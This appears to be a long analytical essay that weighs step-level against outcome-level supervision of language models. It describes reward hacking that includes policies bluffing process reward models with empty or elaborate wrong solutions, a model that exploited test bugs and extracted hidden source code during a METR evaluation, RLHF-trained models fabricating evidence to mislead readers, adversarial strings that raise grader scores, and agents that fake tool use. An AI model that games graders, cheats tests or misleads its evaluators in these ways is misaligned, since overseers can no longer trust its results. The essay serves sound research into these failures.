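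Experiments could test the claim about outcomes by giving policies a way to tamper with their results that takes several actions. The claim would gain support if policies trained on results tampered and policies trained on immediate approval did not. If the approval-trained policies also learned to tamper, perhaps because their grader had come to prefer steps that tend to precede good results, that would weaken the claim. Testing the stronger claim about approval-directed agents requires evidence of why a policy chose a step, and the step alone doesn't show that.

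### Steps that a program can check

Formal proofs are the main exception to premise 2. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) includes a short proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

1. A (assumption)
2. B (assumption)
3. A (from line 1)
4. B → A (from lines 2 and 3, dropping the assumption B)

One more step of the same kind drops the assumption A and gives A → (B → A). Each line is either an assumption or the result of applying a named rule to named lines, so a program can check it by comparing symbols, and fluent wording doesn't affect the result.

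Some defenders want to extend such checks beyond proofs. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a model's work consists of building blocks that each declare what kind of input they take and what kind of output they return. The researchers derive a contract from each declaration, which is a test that a program can run on the step. They distinguish this from a PRM, which predicts whether a step is good, and say the test is exhaustive where it concerns only the structure of the output. But a program can confirm that a block returned the required list of dates without checking whether the dates are right.

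Valid steps can still be useless. Lightman and colleagues report that early in the collection of PRM800K, when labellers extended solutions one acceptable step at a time, they often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. A formal proof avoids this problem because it must end with the theorem. That requirement is a check on the outcome, so formal proof checking, the most secure form of step grading, supervises the outcome as well as the steps.

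How far this reply holds depends on how much useful reasoning people can translate into a form that a program can check, and on whether errors reappear in the translation. Exact checking would be a weak defense if policies learned to produce valid proofs of statements slightly different from the ones people meant.

### A problem that is easier to police

In the remaining reply, defenders accept that training produces steps that look better than they are, but say a misleading step on a page is easier to deal with than a hidden scheme to influence results. Byrnes, who largely agrees, expects the explanations attached to proposed steps to grow more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, and even disinformation where auditors cannot check the facts. He still thinks this is much less bad than a system that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape. Karnofsky makes the same case, and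 it also motivates MONA, which Filan (2025) describes as an attempt to address multi-step reward hacking.

Much depends on whether anyone notices the flaws. Christiano argued that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent becomes careless, and someone soon notices that something is wrong. Christiano makes an exception for an overseer who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. The objection suggests a broader exception, because a grader that misses well-hidden errors rewards concealment even if nobody intends it to.

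The number of steps also matters, because a reviewer who can check any one step in a minute may still not know whether 5,000 of them add up to a safe plan. In a comment on Ought's post, Ivan Vendrov doubted that process-based systems remain easier to understand as they become more complex. He thought that if he knew what outcome a machine learning system had been optimized for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs chosen to break them, but he expected such inputs to be easier to generate automatically for the machine learning system, and so easier to guard against. He concluded that people might do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome.

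Mathematics is a poor place to settle this disagreement. Uesato and colleagues note that bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to wrong answers, so rewarding answers already encourages sound steps, whereas in other domains bad behavior such as manipulation can improve the measured result. A better test would use a task from one of those other domains and give two teams the same number of reviewer hours, one to audit steps and the other to specify and stress-test the outcome. If the team auditing steps missed more of the serious failures, that would confirm Vendrov's doubt.

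## Is a step easier to judge than a final answer?

The first reply is that a grader catches a false step more often than a false answer. Whether this is true depends on how the trainer would otherwise judge the answer. A program can compare the answer with a key or run it against tests, or a person or language model can read it and decide whether it is good. Each method lets different mistakes through.

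| How the trainer judges the final answer | Typical work | How bad work passes |
|---|---|---|
| A program matches it to a key | A word problem with a whole-number answer | Faulty reasoning, or a guess, ends in the right answer |
| A program runs it against tests | Software | The software passes the tests without doing its job |
| Someone reads it | An essay, a research plan, business advice | The reader finds it convincing |

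### Answers matched to a key

Nobody can persuade a program that only matches final answers, but it misses errors in the earlier steps, which are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions by 12 open models to four sets of mathematics problems and had experts with doctoral-level training look for the first error in each. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school word problems. On the three harder sets, the figures were 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8%, the last for olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. Every model made more of these errors on harder problems, and none was much worse than the rest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better on the same problems.

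Matching final answers to the key also becomes less mechanical on harder problems. Answers to the grade-school problems are whole numbers, so a program can compare the digits. For their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues had a language model compare the final answers with the key. They discarded the fewer than 1% of solutions that failed this comparison although the experts found no mistake in them. In these cases, mostly olympiad problems, either the experts had missed something or the key or the comparison was wrong.

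The face-mask solution comes from a 2022 experiment in which Uesato and colleagues tested what happens to a model's reasoning when it trains on answers alone. They used grade-school problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned by imitating solutions that people had written, a form of process supervision that needs no grader. The other started from five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

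The imitating version got 22.3% of the test answers wrong and the answer-trained version 23.5%, so checking answers hardly distinguished them. Human raters then checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each version, and found a wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating version's solutions and 19.8% of the answer-trained version's.

Those two percentages are averages over pairs of raters who often disagreed. If a solution counts as flawed only when both raters marked it, the rate is 7.9% for the answer-trained version and 4.8% for the imitating version. If one rater's mark is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. The answer-trained version looks worse either way, but both raters marked only about a quarter of the solutions that at least one of them marked. These were grade-school problems, and the raters already knew that the final answers were right.

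### Software run against tests

Tests also give results that fluent writing can't change, but a capable model can look for ways to pass them without doing the task. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, saw this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

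The estimate depends heavily on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 24-fold difference shows that passing the tests had become a very different measurement from doing the task, but not that most of the model's successes were cheats, because a few long tasks weigh heavily in the estimate. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen for a public model in the same setup, although METR thinks the prompts and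 task wording also affect such rates. Any cheating METR missed would inflate even the lowest figure.

METR's definition of cheating depends on how the model got its result, which the test result doesn't show. To separate cheats from solutions, METR had to look at what the model did along the way, so judging the outcome properly required some judgment of the process.

### Work that someone reads

Most work has no answer key or set of tests, so readers have to judge its quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure how RLHF training changes what readers accept. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model to score well on a reward model that predicts human judgments. They ran experiments on two kinds of task where they could check correctness without relying on the readers.

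In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote Python programs. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one on the preferences of users on a public chatbot site. For programming, they lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

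The researchers then paid 35 freelancers and 10 engineering students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The judges had up to three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. In all three setups, they approved a larger share of the outputs from after training, but the share that was correct barely changed.

| Setup | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
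|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the second of these setups. After training, the reading model fabricated evidence that readers found more believable, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote tangled code, and its wrong programs often passed all three to five unseen tests that a judge had written on the spot. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these misled readers far less often when they were wrong.

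A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, undermines these results. They examined the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence there for the original claims. A note on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, adds that an AI model, Fable 5, found truncated inputs and possible faults in the reinforcement learning code. The writer of the note has not checked these findings.

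Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval rewards a model for misleading people, but their work undermines the measurement of how large the effect is. Even before training, readers who had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage accepted more than 40% of wrong answers, and this figure depends less on the disputed code. They had no time to read the whole passage, so they were largely judging the argument.

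Nobody in these experiments graded individual steps. Wen and colleagues suggest testing finer-grained feedback, but the tricks they describe suggest that it would help only partly. A grader who checks each quotation against the passage will catch an invented one. But if the model quotes only the real sentences that support the wrong answer, every quotation passes, because the error is in the selection and not in any single step.

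### How well graders judge steps

ProcessBench is the standard test of this skill. It contains 3,400 solutions, and a grader has to name the earliest wrong step in each or declare every step correct. The benchmark's score, called F1, combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader identifies exactly the right step, and b is the share of flawless solutions that it approves. A grader that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores zero.

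*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares its step grader with earlier ones. The table gives the two accuracies on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sets, and the average F1 over all four.

| Grader | Flawed solutions, exact first error found | Flawless solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic value labels | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| A Qwen model trained on PRM800K's human labels | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
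| GenPRM (2025), which reasons before each verdict | 68.8% | 79.7% | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters (2026) | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI (2024) | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

PRMs have improved greatly since Math-Shepherd, but the best one here still trails a general model from 2024 that the testers simply prompted to look for errors. The comparison includes no general model from 2025 or 2026, so it gives little evidence of how well the strongest current systems can judge steps. It suggests that skill at solving problems carries over to judging them, which makes it less likely that a weak grader can supervise a strong policy just by judging smaller steps.

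The labels also matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained with large-scale step supervision got the best overall result on ProcessBench, while one trained on inferred "pseudo-labels" scored very low. Inferred labels can work, though. A PRM trained on the majority-vote labels of Rahman and colleagues scored 67.5, well above the Qwen model trained on human labels.

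A single step is sometimes harder to judge than the whole solution, because it can look wrong until the solver uses it later. A model may try an odd substitution, notice a contradiction and turn back, and a grader who sees only the substitution will mark it as an error. In Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis, a grader without access to later steps found the first error in 49.2% of cases, blamed a different step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. When the grader could see later steps, the share of wrongly placed errors fell to 15.7%. For this reason GPRM, unlike a standard PRM, reads the rest of the solution before it judges a step.

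If the trainer only wants to reject flawed solutions, a grader can flag the wrong step and still be useful, because it rejects the solution anyway. But if the trainer wants to tell the policy which step to change, flagging the wrong step is as harmful as missing the error, and perhaps more so. The benchmark counts both as failures when measuring accuracy on flawed solutions, so its accuracy figure understates how often a grader would reject those solutions.

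Human experts provided the benchmark's ground-truth labels, and they found the job hard. Zheng and colleagues first had them work without reference solutions, but experts who were unsure how to solve a problem hesitated, which made them slower and less accurate. The researchers then gave them the reference solutions and answers. Three experts marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because three experts never agreed or the marks failed the comparison with the reference answers.

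Even among the solutions Zheng and colleagues kept, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the flawless grade-school ones. The researchers acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from particularly challenging problems, so a grader probably does better on the remaining ones than on everything a policy writes.

People also disagree about steps outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers AI agents that use tools such as search or a database. According to the summary on CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI papers, it has 8,509 human step labels on 1,000 runs, with 89.1% agreement. A run averages about 8.5 steps, so if disagreements fell on steps at random, two people would agree about every step in about 37% of runs of that length.

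Language models also disagree about which steps are wrong. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) compared how GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 judged more than 60,000 steps of solutions to AIME 2024, an American math competition. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of the steps wrong, including nearly all of the 10.1% that Claude marked wrong. If Claude was right about every step, GPT-5-mini rejected about one correct step in ten.

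The most direct evidence that steps are easier to judge comes from Uesato and colleagues, who trained an outcome reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human verdicts on the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcomes it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. The result was similar for the last step alone, so the difficulty of forecasting from early steps doesn't explain it. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is simpler for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given.

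If the first reply is right, this is the result we would expect from a grader without a key. Uesato and colleagues warn that it may hold only in domains like theirs, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer. In the Omni-MATH figures, that condition fails even within mathematics once the problems get hard. The people who judged the steps also had a reference solution, so the finding concerns what the model learned to recognize, not what an unaided person would notice.

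### Ten steps, one of them false

Small error rates per step add up over a solution. Suppose a step grader wrongly rejects 5% of good steps and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones, and passes a solution only if it accepts all ten of its steps. For a correct solution, the chance of passing is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and for a solution with exactly one bad step it is

0.95⁹ × 0.20 ≈ 0.13

The 5% rate of wrong rejections is a little high for current graders. GPRM passed 78.3% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps, and this implies that it wrongly rejected about 3% of steps. GPT-5-mini may have rejected one good step in ten, though, and a grader with that rate would pass only 35% of correct ten-step solutions. The 20% rate of missed errors is harder to check, because the 27.5% of flawed solutions on which GPRM failed include both errors it missed and errors it placed at the wrong step.

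A correct ten-step solution is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely to pass as one with a single bad step, because the other nine steps cancel out. Splitting the same work into more steps therefore doesn't help the grader tell the two apart unless the smaller steps also make the mistake easier to see. Otherwise, it only makes the grader reject more correct solutions. The gap is larger when a flawed solution contains several mistakes. With three bad steps among the ten, its chance of passing drops to about 0.6%.

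The share of passing solutions that are correct depends on the policy. If half of the policy's solutions are correct and the rest each have one bad step, 83% of those that pass are correct. If only one in ten is correct, as might happen on a hard problem, the share falls to about 35%.

Now let the policy make 20 attempts at a problem it cannot solve, each with one bad step. The chance that at least one gets through is

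1 − (1 − 0.126)²⁰ ≈ 0.93

A trainer who searches until a solution passes the grader will nearly always end up with a wrong one, even though the grader catches four out of five bad steps. An answer key would reject every attempt that ended in a wrong answer.

These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent across steps and attempts, but real graders repeat their mistakes. Suppose this grader always accepts one kind of bad step, which makes up a fifth of all bad steps, and always rejects the other kinds. If all 20 attempts contain the same bad step, the chance that any of them passes is only about 20%, which is the chance that the step is of the accepted kind. So before training, consistent errors can make the grader safer than calculated.

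Training reverses this by shifting the policy's mistakes towards the kind that the grader accepts, such as false steps that begin with "clearly". Once all of the mistakes are of that kind, a flawed solution passes 63% of the time and a correct one only 60%, because the flawed solution has nine good steps that the grader might wrongly reject, while the correct one has ten. This is a worst case, since it assumes a mistake that the grader never catches and a policy that finds it.

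### What step grading adds to each kind of answer

When an answer key exists and only the answer matters, the first reply fails, because the step grader takes more work and adds wrong rejections and wrong acceptances to a check that had almost none. Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained model gave answers nearly as good as their imitation-trained model's, with 1 to 4 tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds.

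The reply is stronger where an answer key exists and the reasoning also matters, for example because a student will read it. In ProcessBench, 52% of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems contained an error. If each flawed solution had a single bad step among ten, adding the example's step grader to the answer check would cut the flawed share to 18%, but it would also reject 40% of the sound solutions. The gain comes from using both checks, since neither can replace the other.

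For software, grading steps would show how the model passed the tests, which is what METR needed to see. But whether to reward the steps is a separate question from whether to inspect them. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, because such training would push the model to conceal its intentions. A developer that rewards clean-looking steps could lose the evidence that exposed the cheating.

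The reply matters most for work that only a reader can judge, because readers can easily approve a persuasive whole answer by mistake. The evidence is also thinnest there, since none of these experiments gave the same people equal time to judge whole answers and single steps without a reference solution. Step grading probably works better when a step's grounds are on the page, as the 85% against 77% in Uesato and colleagues' experiment suggests. It helps less with a decision like the email to the bolt supplier, or when the fault is something the writer left out.

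The solutions in ProcessBench came from general open models not trained to satisfy the graders under test. Deliberately corrupted reasoning is a slightly stronger test, but measuring how fast the 20% grows requires training a policy against the grader.

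## What happens when a model is trained hard against a step grader

A solution can fool a step grader by chance, or because training has reinforced whatever fools the grader. Best-of-N selection does not train on the score, so only the first kind of failure can occur, and process reward models (PRMs) do well under it.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues had a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out competition problems. Their PRM picked one solution per problem, and 78.2% of its picks had the right answer. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, which takes the most common answer, whatever the number of candidates, and its lead widened as the number grew. On one trigonometry problem, only about one solution in a thousand was correct, and the PRM ranked a correct one first.

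The PRM also scored higher on American school exams and math contests too recent to have been in the models' original training data, with each method choosing among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
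| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's set concentrated on wrong solutions that earlier PRMs had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and only the kind of supervision varied. Step labels again produced the better reward model at every amount of data they tried.

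On the easiest problems, their outcome model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew, because a larger search turned up wrong solutions that it overrated. The PRM's accuracy did not fall. This supports the first reply, that steps are harder to game than answers, but only for selecting among candidates and only against a learned outcome model. A program with an answer key would not have made the outcome model's mistakes.

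The PRM also missed errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls are the color she gave him, so the answer is 1/3. In the chosen solution, the model reasoned that there are five colors and so five ways to return the same color, which misses the second ball and gives 1/6. The PRM accepted that step. The model made this mistake without being rewarded for it, and RL on the PRM's score would have reinforced it.

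How safe selection is depends on what the policy ordinarily produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a toy model that has five possible outputs, comparing best-of-N selection with an idealized form of training under two flawed graders. The first grader overrates two bad outputs that the model rarely produces. Training against it raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as the pressure increased. The second grader makes its largest error on an output that the model already produces often, and with it both selection and training made the results worse from the start. Lightman and colleagues' PRM probably did well partly because the mistakes it missed were uncommon in the solutions it had to choose from.

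### How far to push: the curves for true and proxy reward

The proxy reward rises throughout training, so a trainer who watches only that number can't tell when to stop. The formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to the true reward imply both the point at which it peaks and the point at which it is back where it began. (As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The logarithm is the natural one.)

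| | Best-of-N | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Gain is largest at | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain is gone at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N works best with about 150 candidates. Searching 1,500 instead loses only about 7% of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. The gain is easier to lose with RL. It disappears at 2.7 times the distance where it peaks, and in Gao and colleagues' runs the distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. A run that continues for about 2.7 times its ideal length therefore ends up no better than the policy it started from, even though its proxy score is higher than ever.

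Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. They are less sure of the RL formula near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They attribute most of the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart failure.

One remedy is to retrain the grader during the run on the policy's latest output. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a run of length d into k rounds with a fresh grader each time changes the gain to

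d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k rounds of retraining, the best distance and the largest gain both grow k-fold, because each round can go as far as its own peak. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds but did not test it. Retraining also costs money, which matters for DeepSeek's decision.

These curves and the newer law of Aouad and colleagues all come from graders of whole responses. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) has the nearest equivalent for step rewards. The researchers worked with an agent, a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. They trained a PRM on 10,000 runs of the starting agent and then trained the agent on the PRM's scores. The process reward on validation data kept rising, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. They suggest that the agent had moved too far from the behavior on which the PRM was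 trained, or that 10,000 runs were too few. Their method repeats the process with the trained agent until the success rate stops improving.

This experiment shows that step rewards can produce the same rise and fall as whole-response rewards, but not which kind of reward does so sooner. In Gao and colleagues' terms, premise 4 of the objection implies that step graders have as large a β as answer graders. A direct test would train both kinds of grader on the same gold labels, at equal cost, and optimize the same policy against each. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

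### Reworded and corrupted solutions

The most detailed attempt to break step graders is *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which increased the pressure in three stages. The first stage involved no optimization. GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench, making four kinds of change that should not affect the score and four that should lower it. The changes that should lower it included pairing a solution with the wrong question, so that a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work appeared under a question about the length of a red rope, and inserting false assumptions, such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20".

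Tiwari and colleagues tested two open 7-billion-parameter graders, one for each meaning of a step score. Skywork's score estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and they used its score for the last step as the score of the whole solution. Qwen's score reflects whether a step contains an error, so they used the lowest step score instead. The table shows the average change in score after each edit.

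| Edit | Should lower the score? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make more concise | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Pair with another question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

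Changes of wording did not affect either grader's scores, as they should not. Corrupted reasoning lowered the scores inconsistently. Skywork's scores hardly changed in response to false assumptions, and Qwen's hardly changed when the question was missing, which suggests that Qwen mostly checks whether the steps agree with one another.

The text and the table conflict on two of these edits. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes mismatched questions, with most of the changes near −0.8, while Qwen largely fails to detect them. In the table, Qwen's average penalty is larger than Skywork's. Skywork's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so no more than about 15% of its scores can have dropped by 0.8 or more. For inserted assumptions, a figure caption describes Qwen as missing them, but its average penalty in the table is 0.78. By both accounts each grader misses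 some corruptions, but it is unclear which grader misses which.

### Text made to raise the score

In the second stage, Tiwari and colleagues had a computer search for short strings of text that would raise a grader's score when added to flawed solutions. They searched using solutions to AIME 2024 problems and tested the strings on solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork grader rose from 0.305 to 0.924. Scores from the two larger graders barely moved. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader's average rose by 0.07 at most, and Qwen's fell slightly with the longest string.

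Each of these averages rests on only eight solutions. Because the two Skywork graders belong to the same family, their results suggest that a larger grader resists this kind of attack better. The abstract's claim that state-of-the-art PRMs are "systematically exploitable" fits the smallest grader in this stage, but not the other two. Failing to find a string doesn't show that none exists, and a policy in training can change every step it writes, not just add strings.

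### Two policies trained on step scores alone

In the third stage, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used the small Skywork grader and the other used Qwen.

With Skywork, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. With Qwen, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 updates, and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy now answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a grader that looks only for errors would not lower its score.

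Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the first policy's higher score came from style. On AIME 2025 problems, which the policy had not trained on, the untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641, a gain of 0.395. When they had the trained policy's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. The wording therefore accounts for 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169 of the gain, and

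0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

The other 57% survived the rewording, and Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component. This part isn't necessarily improved reasoning. Rewording keeps the false steps along with the true ones, so a solution whose errors the grader misses will keep its undeserved score. It also preserves other superficial features, such as the number of steps and how sophisticated the solution seems, so style in a broader sense may account for more than 43%.

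The 43% could also be too high. Rewording an ordinary solution lowered the larger Skywork grader's score by 0.02 on average, and if the small grader behaves similarly, the share falls to about 38%. Rewording may also make the error in a false step easier to see, in which case style doesn't explain the whole drop.

A more serious weakness of the runs is that the policy was too weak to have much accuracy to lose. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one correct answer. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded the same policy for correct answers. If that policy had also stayed at one problem in 30, the flat accuracy would reflect the model's size more than the step rewards. The experiment therefore can't show that step rewards work worse than outcome rewards, or that a policy capable of solving the problems would have bluffed.

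It does show that training greatly increased the number of false acceptances. Skywork's score is supposed to be a probability of success, so an average above 0.8 should mean that more than 80% of the solutions are correct, but at least 96% were wrong. Comparing the scores with the share of correct solutions needs no control run.

### The same failure in other training runs

Other researchers have seen similar collapses, some with larger policies. In *Stop Summation* (2025), RL on a PRM's scores led a policy to answer math problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The researchers attribute this to the PRM scoring each step without seeing whether anything follows, so it gives a high score to "Thank you.", which could be a harmless opening to a good solution. To fix this, they added a reward based on the known answer, which an empty reply can't earn.

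The kind of labels also matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a PRM trained on the human step labels of PRM800K with one trained without human labels. Policies eventually hacked both, but they began hacking the second much later, at around the 100th update, and in a milder way. Their solutions became much shorter but still made sense, and one began correctly by splitting |2n − 7| = 3 into its two cases. To find the cause, the researchers trained a third PRM in the ordinary way, but with labels generated by the second PRM instead of human labels. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against it, the trivial kind of hacking disappeared.

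The difference therefore seems to come from the labels. This counts against the view that human judgments of steps give the safest training signal. One possible explanation is that PRM800K's labellers judged steps in solutions that models wrote before any such training, and those solutions seldom consisted of a greeting. But these experiments compare only a few graders, and a grader that delays hacking does not necessarily prevent it.

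*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained to judge other models' responses. A process reward measured how closely the model's critiques matched critiques written by people. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model had covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Also penalizing irrelevant points worked for a while, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and the process reward rose sharply while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments first, which closes that loophole but may leave others open.

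### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

These experiments are small compared with the training behind commercial models. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a much larger effort in January 2025, when it introduced a reasoning model trained mainly by RL. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, summarizes the company's account of its failed attempts. DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them for three reasons:

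- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to reward the process "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the developer then has to keep retraining the grader.

The first two reasons are about label quality and would apply even if nobody trained a policy on the labels. Only the third is about Goodhart's law. DeepSeek published no curves to support it, so it is an experienced team's account rather than a measurement.

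A revised version of the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that DeepSeek avoided all learned graders for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had found them susceptible to hacking in large-scale RL. Instead, it trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on two rules that a program can check. One rewards a correct answer or code that passes its tests, and the other rewards the required format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

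The scale of this run helps explain the company's caution. The run made 10,400 updates with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions in all. A trick that appears in one in a million solutions, which a best-of-N search almost never finds, would appear about five times in this run even if training never made it more common.

DeepSeek did train reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which rules can't score, and used them in a later stage. That stage had 1,700 updates, but DeepSeek added the preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This amounts to stopping before the peak on Gao and colleagues' curve. The helpfulness reward model judged only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

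Rewarding only answers also left DeepSeek-R1-Zero free to reason in ways that people find hard to follow, one of the problems process supervision is meant to prevent. The model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

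*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to hacking and PRMs as more prone to rewarding length and wordiness. Its reason is that outcome models check answers against the truth, which holds for a program with an answer key but is much less true of a model trained to predict whether an answer is right, like the one whose accuracy slipped in Lightman and colleagues' search. DeepSeek's "inevitably" is also too strong as a general rule, since Rahman and colleagues got better results from training on a step grader's verdicts than on known answers.

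### Agents that go through the motions

In the experiments so far, the policy writes only text. A research agent also searches the web or queries a database, so it also matters whether the agent uses what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learned to make tool calls without relying on the results, which the paper calls *tool-call hacking*.

Such agents usually train on a reward of the form

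R = λ · format + (1 − λ) · answer

where the format score checks that the agent's tool calls and tags are well formed, the answer score measures whether the final answer is right, and λ sets the balance. An agent can earn both scores by issuing a correctly written search, ignoring what comes back and answering from memory. Ma and colleagues describe two signs of this. The agent's calls collapse onto one or two favorite tools, whatever the question, and replacing the search results with something meaningfully different doesn't change the reasoning or the answer.

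Tool-call hacking partly supports the objection. The format score is a crude step reward because it rewards each call for looking right, and the policy learned to make calls that look right. But outcome supervision is mostly to blame, because the answer score gives full credit for a lucky or remembered answer. Ma and colleagues propose adding more feedback on steps to fix this.

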